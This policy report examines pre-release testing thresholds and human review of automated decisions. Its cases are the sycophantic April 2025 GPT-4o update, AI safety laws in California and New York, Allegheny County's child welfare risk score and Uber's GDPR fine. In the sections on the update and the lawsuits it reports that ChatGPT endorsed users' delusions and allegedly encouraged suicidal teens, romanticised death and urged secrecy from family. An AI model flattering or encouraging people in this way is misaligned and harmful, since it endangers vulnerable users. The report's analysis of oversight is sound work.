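An approval rating is an average, so serious harm to a small share of users barely changes it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI. Suppose an update raises the share of users who approve of its answers from 80% to 82%, but also pushes one user in 100,000, or 5,000 people, into a mental health crisis each week. Even if all of them pressed thumbs-down, they would lower the approval rate by no more than 0.001 percentage points. Some would probably press thumbs-up, because a person with a delusion may welcome an answer that endorses it.

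A bigger A/B test is of limited help. Suppose two users in 100,000 have a crisis in an ordinary week and the update raises that to three. If a test gives the update to 50,000 users, there is a 61% chance that it harms none of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level, the company would need about 4 million users in each group, and the trial would itself cause about 40 additional crises. The company would also need a way to recognise crises, which a thumbs-up button doesn't provide.

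Testing the rare situation directly takes much less effort and harms nobody. Testers could write 1,000 conversations in which a user describes a paranoid belief or a reckless plan, then count how often the model endorses it. If the old version does so 10 times and the new one 30 times, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Such a test works only if its designers think of the right situations and run it long enough. A reassuring remark that is harmless in a first reply may do considerable harm in the fiftieth, and OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

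### The parts of a release threshold

A release threshold is a pre-deployment threshold that a developer applies to a new model or update. It needs a measured property, a limit, a person who decides and a consequence. In the example above, the property would be the share of test conversations in which the model endorses the belief or plan, and the limit might be 1%. An executive outside the product team could decide whether the test was valid and whether the model had passed. The developer would not release an update that failed.

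OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before launching the April 2025 update, so it had no result to compare with a limit. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, so models released since then should have been tested for it. It also said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It promised to act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. Other promises included an early trial for volunteers and a list of known limitations with every update, however small.

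These commitments include a property to test and a consequence for failing, but in its account OpenAI did not set a limit or say who would decide. Some room for judgement is sensible, because a numerical limit catches only what someone has thought to measure, and in this case the testers' impressions were the company's only warning. But outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept its promise at a later launch if it never stated what result would have stopped that launch.

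### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), court filings in his family's case indicate that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did, and encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it could not have contributed to his death. If the family's account is right, ChatGPT was already dangerous to some users, and going back to an earlier version of GPT-4o did not make it safe.

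By December 2026, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after the rollback. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). A test that scores replies one at a time would be unlikely to flag either word.

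Another plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder, alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also filed suits. Many of their accusations resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

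A central dispute in the San Francisco litigation is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family generally has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside those rules. The families could still sue for negligence. The company's testing would then matter more, because a court would ask what a careful developer would have checked before release and how it would have responded to its testers' doubts.

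### California's two chatbot laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first companion chatbot law, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish the protocol's details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

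This is a condition for operating a chatbot, but an operator meets it by having a protocol, and the law sets no maximum failure rate. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A high count could mean that the software detects distress well or that it reacts to harmless remarks, and operators need not report an estimate of how many people in distress it missed.

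The second law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. From July 2027, operators must also complete an assessment of the risks to minors before releasing a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot, according to the official digest published by CalMatters (2026). The assessment must summarise the results of any tests for the harms the law covers. Independent auditors will check compliance, and children who suffer actual harm from a violation can sue.

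The bill became weaker on its way through the legislature. In April, its sponsors said it would explicitly require measures against sycophancy. Earlier digests described a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor, which would have been a vague threshold. The digest of the final version describes the assessment and the audits but not this duty. Earlier versions would have required every audit report to go to the state's attorney general. Under the final version, the attorney general has to request a copy for cause and keep it confidential.

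Even the duty to assess depends on what the operator judges to be a substantial modification. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the changes to be "fairly subtle". A company that sincerely believed the same about its next update might conclude that it needed no new assessment.

### Thresholds for severe risks

AI companies have more formal thresholds for catastrophic risks than for everyday behaviour. Before releasing one of its most advanced models, OpenAI checks whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or create a biological weapon. Frameworks for these risks usually define a level of capability and the safeguards a company must have in place once a model reaches it, so a company can sometimes still release a model that crosses the threshold.

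Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, which could leave less time to test each new model. The threshold applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

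A threshold based on expectation lets a company prepare before the danger arrives, which is useful if safeguards take months to build. But the decision then depends on a forecast, which outsiders can't repeat as they could a test. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously in this case, but a company under more commercial pressure could use it to decide that it expected nothing unusual.

Outside assessors can correct a company's view of itself if they have access to its internal data. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because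 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

### How New York removed its ban

New York came close to setting a release threshold in law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul signed on condition that lawmakers amend the Act, and the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 has no such prohibition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the ban was one of several provisions removed from the Act, which takes effect in its amended form on 1 January 2027.

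| | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of an unreasonably risky model | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Size of harm covered | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

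The amended Act largely follows a California law on advanced models that took effect in January 2026. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. It must also follow that framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* interprets this approach as asking companies to show that they have considered the risks, without dictating how they achieve safety.

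Neither version would have stopped the GPT-4o update. The original ban covered weapons of mass destruction and certain conduct by models acting autonomously. The amended definition covers expert-level help with such weapons, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. It also requires the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident. If a chatbot harmed 5,000 people in 5,000 separate conversations by agreeing with them, the total would be far above 50 but would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. The Act also does not require developers to include sycophancy results in the report they must publish with each new model.

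### Government access before release

The federal government began examining some models before release in 2026, under arrangements much less public than New York's. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement.

Officials have nevertheless kept models off the market. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration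 was refusing to release information about the framework.

Unlike OpenAI's promises and New York's law, this arrangement has a consequence that a developer cannot ignore. But without a published property or limit, a developer can't know in advance what would make a model unacceptable, and the public can't tell whether officials withheld a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason. The public's doubt is reasonable when the same government was in court with Anthropic over the company's refusal to accept "any lawful use" of its models.

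### Should companies set their own thresholds?

The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the law in New York, all let a company write its own threshold, judge whether a model meets it and change it later. One defence of this is that developers know their models best and can respond quickly. OpenAI identified the fault in GPT-4o over a weekend. California's legislators were proposing measures against sycophancy a year later, and seem to have dropped the word before the bill passed. OpenAI could also switch every user back to the old model within a day, so the bad release did less lasting damage than it would have if customers had held their own copies.

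That defence is convincing for detecting and fixing problems after release. It is weaker for the decision to launch, because the company that stands to lose from a delay also decides whether the evidence justifies one. OpenAI's decision-makers knew about the testers' doubts but gave more weight to the users' approval.

New York's Act holds companies to what they publish, but this rewards vagueness. If a developer promises to withhold any model that gives useful help on more than 1% of test questions about biological weapons, the state could fine it for releasing a model that scores 2%. A developer that promises only to "take test results into account" could release the same model with little risk of a penalty. The fines are also small. The Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Injured people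 have no right under the Act to sue over violations.

Companies can loosen their thresholds too. Under the amended Act, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The wording appears to allow a company to relax a limit, release a model that the old limit would have blocked, and publish the change up to 30 days later. The report due at release must summarise the risk assessment, so a careful reader might notice the change sooner.

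Independent audits would help, depending on what the auditors check. Auditors under SB 1119 will report whether an operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, so a company could pass even if its chatbot behaved badly. At the federal level, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The government has not yet published the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which are due by the end of January 2027.

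Developers could still do much of the work of designing tests without making the final judgment on the results. They would publish the threshold before testing starts and give an outside evaluator enough access to run the test and repeat it. A company could relax a threshold that proved too strict, but the change would apply only to models whose testing had not yet begun, so the company could not use it to pass a model that had just failed.

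## Human reviewers and the child welfare score in Allegheny County

A test before release can show how often a system goes wrong, but not which of its later decisions will be wrong. Many deployers therefore have a person check each recommendation. Some of the most detailed evidence on how well this works comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, staff there have had a computer-generated risk score to help them decide whether to investigate reports of child neglect.

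### How the score works

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses records on everyone named in the report, including past contact with child protection, courts and jail, but it does not use their race. The software converts the estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers about a twentieth of the children in the data used to build the model. If a household has several children, staff see only the highest score.

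State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, so the score matters only for the other, larger category of reports, which mostly allege neglect. A screener reviews the allegations and the family's records before running the tool, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's human services department, says that if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number. The software then sets the decision to "investigate", and only a supervisor can override it. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the software sets the decision to "don't investigate". The department says supervisors regularly override these defaults.

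The investigator who visits the family never sees the score. Families can't see it either, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, so a parent who suspects that a high score led to the visit can't check or dispute it. WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that by January 2023 the US Justice Department was looking into concerns that the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities.

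The county still appears to use the tool in 2026. The Allegheny County DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it in the present tense. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, a July 2026 article by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also does so and treats the version introduced in 2019 as the latest.

### What staff did when the score was wrong

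When a reviewer agrees with a score, it is usually impossible to tell whether the reviewer checked it or just accepted it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a software fault to tell these apart. After the launch, some database queries returned zero instead of details of a family's history, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice.

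Staff took the score into account. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, probably because it investigates as many as it has resources for. But it chose different reports after the launch. It investigated 71% of those whose correct score called for a "mandatory" investigation (the earlier name for the high-risk default), up from 58% before.

Staff did not follow the score blindly, though. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Their extra caution seems to have been justified, because investigators opened a case in more than half of the underestimated reports that staff passed to them, compared with 15% of the rest.

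Staff were less good at catching scores that overstated the danger to a child than scores that understated it. Outside the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear correction of scores that were too high. Within the top range, staff still investigated 57% of the cases that the fault had marked mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases marked mandatory.

The results also don't prove that staff noticed the errors. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that caseworkers at the time made their own recommendation before they ran the tool. Many may have based their decision on the phone call and given the score little weight. That protects families when the score is wrong, but it also means staff make little use of accurate scores.

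*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) repeated the same researchers' 2020 analysis with regression methods. It again found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, but it also found "a slight tendency of automation bias" in cases where staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

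Cheng and colleagues compared what staff did between 2016 and 2018 with a hypothetical policy based on the score alone, under which the county would have investigated every report scoring 15 or more. After the county sent them corrected data, they published new figures in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

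| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The researchers conclude that workers reduced the algorithm's disparity by 10.8 points. But the first two rows show that investigation rates for both Black and white children stayed close to what they were before, so workers may only have declined to adopt the score's disparity rather than corrected it.

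The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off. Reports scoring 15 or more included 58% of the children, although the top six steps of a 20-step scale should contain about 30%. This is probably because the first version of the tool showed the highest result from two models and all the children in a report. The imagined 15-point policy would therefore have investigated more children of both races than staff did. If the county had investigated only the reports marked mandatory, it would have reached 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 percentage points is smaller than under the 15-point policy, but a Black child would have been 1.56 times as likely as a white child to be in an investigated family, compared with 1.36 times under the 15-point policy.

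Interviews with staff help explain why they departed from the score. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes one worker who looked at the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and who said that someone's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The tool counts old records whether or not they are relevant to the current allegation.

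Stapleton and colleagues now think that neither the score alone nor staff using the tool can be called more accurate. In the first analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff with the tool for 46.5%. In the second, which used new data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. This measure of accuracy is also doubtful, because an investigation can change the outcome that the tool is meant to predict.

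County officials called the research "hypothetical", and Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison "purely theoretical" because nobody designed the tool to run without people. That fairly describes how Allegheny uses the tool. But Cheng and colleagues chose the comparison because critics feared that an agency might one day automate these decisions to save money, and their figures are a good reason not to automate them.

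Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made with the tool to those staff had made without it. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. After the launch, the gap shrank by 3.3 points overall and by 6.0 points among the highest-scoring reports, about 65% of that group's original gap. The researchers attribute much of the reduction to the high-risk default, which limits reviewers' discretion.

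One team credits human judgement with reducing bias, and the other credits a rule that constrains that judgement. The findings are compatible because the first team compared staff's decisions with the score, while the second compared them with staff's earlier decisions. Staff can be less biased than the score overall and still treat high-risk families more evenly when a rule limits their discretion.

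The developers' evidence for a smaller gap is stronger among high-scoring reports than across all reports. The overall gap fell sharply in the tool's first year and then widened again, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant effect on disparities, although they studied a shorter period. Stanford researchers commissioned by the county estimated a 32% reduction in the investigation gap, but Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) does not mark that result as statistically significant. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract, still work with the county and have interests in a data consultancy.

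The default also has a drawback. Among high-scoring reports, more investigations ended without any child going into foster care within six months. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that these families may still have received useful help. Some may have, but others went through an intrusive investigation without benefiting from it.

### Why reviewers often fail

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a pilot relies on cockpit warnings and stops looking for trouble. In an error of commission, a person acts on a bad recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary invasive test. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure make people more likely to over-rely on a system, and having to answer for the decision makes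 them less likely to.

People can also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found a milder reaction in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. They did not object in principle to using the tool.

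Research on other systems is less encouraging than the Allegheny studies. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide that oversight. Green also warned that such policies give false reassurance, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who signs off on it.

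An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, supports that warning. In it, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that was fair. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so someone who judges one application at a time may have no way to see it. Statistics on groups, like those Amsterdam collected, are a better way to find it.

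Language models pose a further problem because they can produce persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by more than 20 percentage points.

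Allegheny's tool showed staff a number with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have helped staff discover the fault but might also have discouraged them from looking at the original records.

Reviewers can make a system's results less fair if they override it more readily for some people than for others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and judges reject the advice for 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white ones. The tool treats the groups equally, but 80 Black and 90 white defendants go free. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not find that reviewers in Allegheny overrode the score selectively by race.

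### When review helps

A reviewer needs information that the system lacks. The tool's first version drew on about 800 items of data, and nobody could weigh those more consistently than a computer. But a teacher can tell a screener that a child came to school hungry this week, which is not yet in any database. Allegheny County DHS reports that staff in Colorado relied less on a similar tool when they had better information from elsewhere.

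The score can also help workers use their own knowledge. In a Colorado trial, researchers gave workers access to a score for only some reports. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that access reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-scoring children. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that fewer children went to hospital with injuries, and that workers with the score seemed freer to concentrate on other details of the allegation. The result on race is tentative because only 4% of the children in that county's system were Black.

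Reviewers need time to use extra information. Allegheny's office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. If a proper check took 30 minutes, the office would need at least five people working eight-hour days with no breaks. Two people would have at most 12 minutes for each report and would have to skip part of the check. A clinician who signs insurance denials in bulk also has too little time to check each case properly.

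Reviewers also need the authority to change the decision, and overriding the tool should be equally easy in either direction. In Allegheny, reviewers need a supervisor's approval to override a high-risk default, but not to investigate a family the tool rates as low risk. This is a reasonable precaution if missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary visit. But it also makes scores that are too high harder to correct, and Fogliato and colleagues found automation bias with those scores.

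Even reviewers with formal authority to override a score may not use it if disagreeing is difficult. Some Allegheny screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, according to the county's summary of interviews by Kawakami (2022). They also felt that managers discounted their feedback. If a manager asks for a written reason only when staff disagree with the score, agreeing is easier. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions would remove that incentive to agree.

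Without feedback, reviewers can't learn when they were right to disagree with the score. Before the county adopted the tool, Allegheny's screeners did not find out what happened to the families they assessed, except in the rare cases when a child died or nearly died. In 2024 the county said it planned to tell screeners which kinds of override improved decisions and which worsened them. That could help a great deal, provided the county judges overrides by what happened to the child, not by whether they matched the score.

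Experience probably matters too. The staff in the 2020 study had learned to assess reports without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well, a question that is more pressing ten years after the launch. New staff could develop the same skill at little expense by practising on reports with the score hidden.

### How to tell whether review works

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is the easiest measure to collect. A rate near zero is a warning sign, unless the system is almost always right. But a rate that looks healthy proves little. If a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers override 100, or 10%, the ones they override may not be the ones that are wrong.

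| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 20 | 20 + 20 = **40** |
| Useless | 50 | 50 | 50 + 50 = **100** |
| Choosing at random | 10 | 90 | 90 + 90 = **180** |

Without any review there would be 100 errors. All three groups override at the same rate, but the good reviewers are right in 80% of their overrides, the second group in 50% and the third in 10%. As a result, the good reviewers remove 60 errors, the second group changes nothing overall, and the third adds 80. When there are only two options and all errors are equally bad, overriding reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

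That break-even point changes when some errors are worse than others. If an agency considers one missed case of serious neglect as bad as five unnecessary investigations, overriding the tool to open an investigation is worthwhile if the decision is right more than one time in six, while overriding it to decline an investigation has to be right more than five times in six. The agency should therefore report the two kinds of override separately for each racial group, so that selective overriding is visible.

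It is hard to measure how often staff are right to override the tool. If they override it and investigate, an investigator visits and may find out whether they were right. If they close the report instead, nobody visits, and the agency may learn of a mistake only if someone reports the child again. The absence of a new report could mean that the child is safe or that nobody has noticed the harm.

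Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer. An agency could take old reports whose outcomes it knows, show some reviewers the correct score and others a wrong one, and compare their decisions. If 30% recommend an investigation when they see the correct low score and 45% do so when they see a false high one, the wrong score has raised the rate by 15 percentage points. The agency should also plant scores that are too low, since Allegheny's staff handled the two kinds of error differently.

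As in Amsterdam's pilot, chance can distort a small test. If reviewers catch eight of ten planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%.

Nobody should plant errors in live cases, where a false score could leave a child in danger or send an investigator to a blameless family. But people may be more careful in an exercise than in their daily work, so real faults are valuable evidence when they occur. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the fault in Allegheny's software because the county had kept the scores its staff saw, could recalculate the correct ones, and was willing to tell outsiders about the failure.

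## Uber's driver deactivations and the European rule on automated decisions

Allegheny County chose to have people make its screening decisions, but companies in the European Union often have to. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of software alone to make decisions that seriously affect someone. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

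### What the authority found

Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and passenger ratings. It temporarily blocked a driver's account when it detected possible fraud, such as an unnecessary detour. It also blocked accounts when ratings were too low, and made the block permanent if they stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

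The case began in 2020, when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained in France on behalf of 171 French drivers. The group added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, dates the conduct from 2018 to 2022 in its summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Some news reports date it from 2020.

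Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber added that the policies "were discontinued years ago" and that drivers now get human review and can appeal. The EDPB's summary confirms that the violations have stopped.

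The figure of 126 is a poor measure of the problem's scale because it covers one year out of five and excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total. Uber's denial is narrower than the finding because it concerns only permanent deactivations. If Uber wins that point on appeal, the court will still have to decide whether the temporary deactivations were lawful.

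### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Losing access to paid work is clearly significant. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* points out that the GDPR does not prohibit a company from scoring or deactivating drivers.

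A decision can be "solely" automated even if a person was involved. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, a symbolic check does not count as human involvement. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Dutch case law, explains that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

A company may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

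A decision may therefore fall outside Article 22 if a reviewer examines the evidence before Uber blocks the account. If the software blocks the account and a person reviews the case only when the driver complains, the original decision was still automated, and Uber needs one of the article's exceptions. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* notes that the authority did not say in its announcement whether Uber had relied on one.

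There is a reasonable case for letting software act first in an emergency. If someone has stolen a driver's login and is using it to pick up passengers, waiting an hour for a reviewer could be dangerous. The case is much weaker for a driver with poor ratings, because ratings build up over many trips and a person has plenty of time to review them.

### What counts as taking part

Dutch judges have disagreed about whether Uber's reviewers did enough to take its decisions outside Article 22. Drivers whom Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam. In 2021 the lower court found that these decisions were not fully automated and refused the drivers information about the algorithm, according to EU Law Analysis (2021). On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for most of the drivers.

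BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the case of four drivers. Uber said that its software used dozens of rules to look for fraud and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required those employees to consider other facts before confirming fraud, so the process formally included human review.

The appeal court wanted evidence that the review by Uber's staff had affected the decisions. Uber didn't explain how its staff had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted those drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the reviewers worked in Kraków, Poland, and that Uber had not shown their work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no figures on how often the reviewers spoke to a driver before making a suspension permanent.

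The fourth driver lost his case because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account. The court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

An interview is a sensible sign of human involvement, because a driver may know about a closed road or a passenger's request that is missing from the data. But an employee could listen to the driver and then confirm whatever the software had recommended. A better test would be whether interviews ever change the outcome. A company could check this by recording what the software recommended, what the reviewer looked at and what the reviewer decided. The Allegheny research suggests that even those records would not prove that reviewers catch the right errors.

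### How human review can reduce a driver's rights

Whether deactivating an innocent driver breaks Article 22 can depend on whether software or a person made the decision. Suppose a platform's software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud, and 100 of them have done nothing wrong. If the software deactivates all 1,000, each decision must fall under one of Article 22's exceptions and come with safeguards. If trained staff instead examine every case and clear 20 of the innocent drivers, the other 80 still lose their income, but Article 22 gives them no right to contest the decision.

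Drivers may also lose the right to an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the Court of Appeal held that this right applies only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 upheld a request for information about a partly automated decision.

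This encourages companies to add a reviewer, which usually helps the people affected, but it also rewards companies for adding the cheapest reviewer a court will accept. Other laws reduce the problem. Drivers can still request their personal data and correct errors in it, and the AI Act's right to an explanation covers some decisions people make using high-risk systems.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps. According to Kaamel's summary, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, and the platform must give reasons and normally answer a request for review in writing within two weeks. The platform must also explain decisions that software only supported, so it cannot avoid this duty by adding a human reviewer. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

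### Two judgments from the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union has made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on a score. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency calculated the probability that she would repay it. The agency argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court reasoned that this would leave a gap, because the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency would have no duty to explain it. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

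The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. In this case the German judges had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If a bank refused 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the agency would probably be making the decision. If it refused 60, that would be less clear, and anyone arguing the point would need the bank's figures.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court reasoned that the right to information exists partly so that people can use their right to contest such decisions, and an explanation they can't understand doesn't help them do that. The company therefore can't just hand over a complex formula. It must describe clearly and concisely how it used the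 person's data to reach the result, and it may do so by showing how different data would have changed the outcome.

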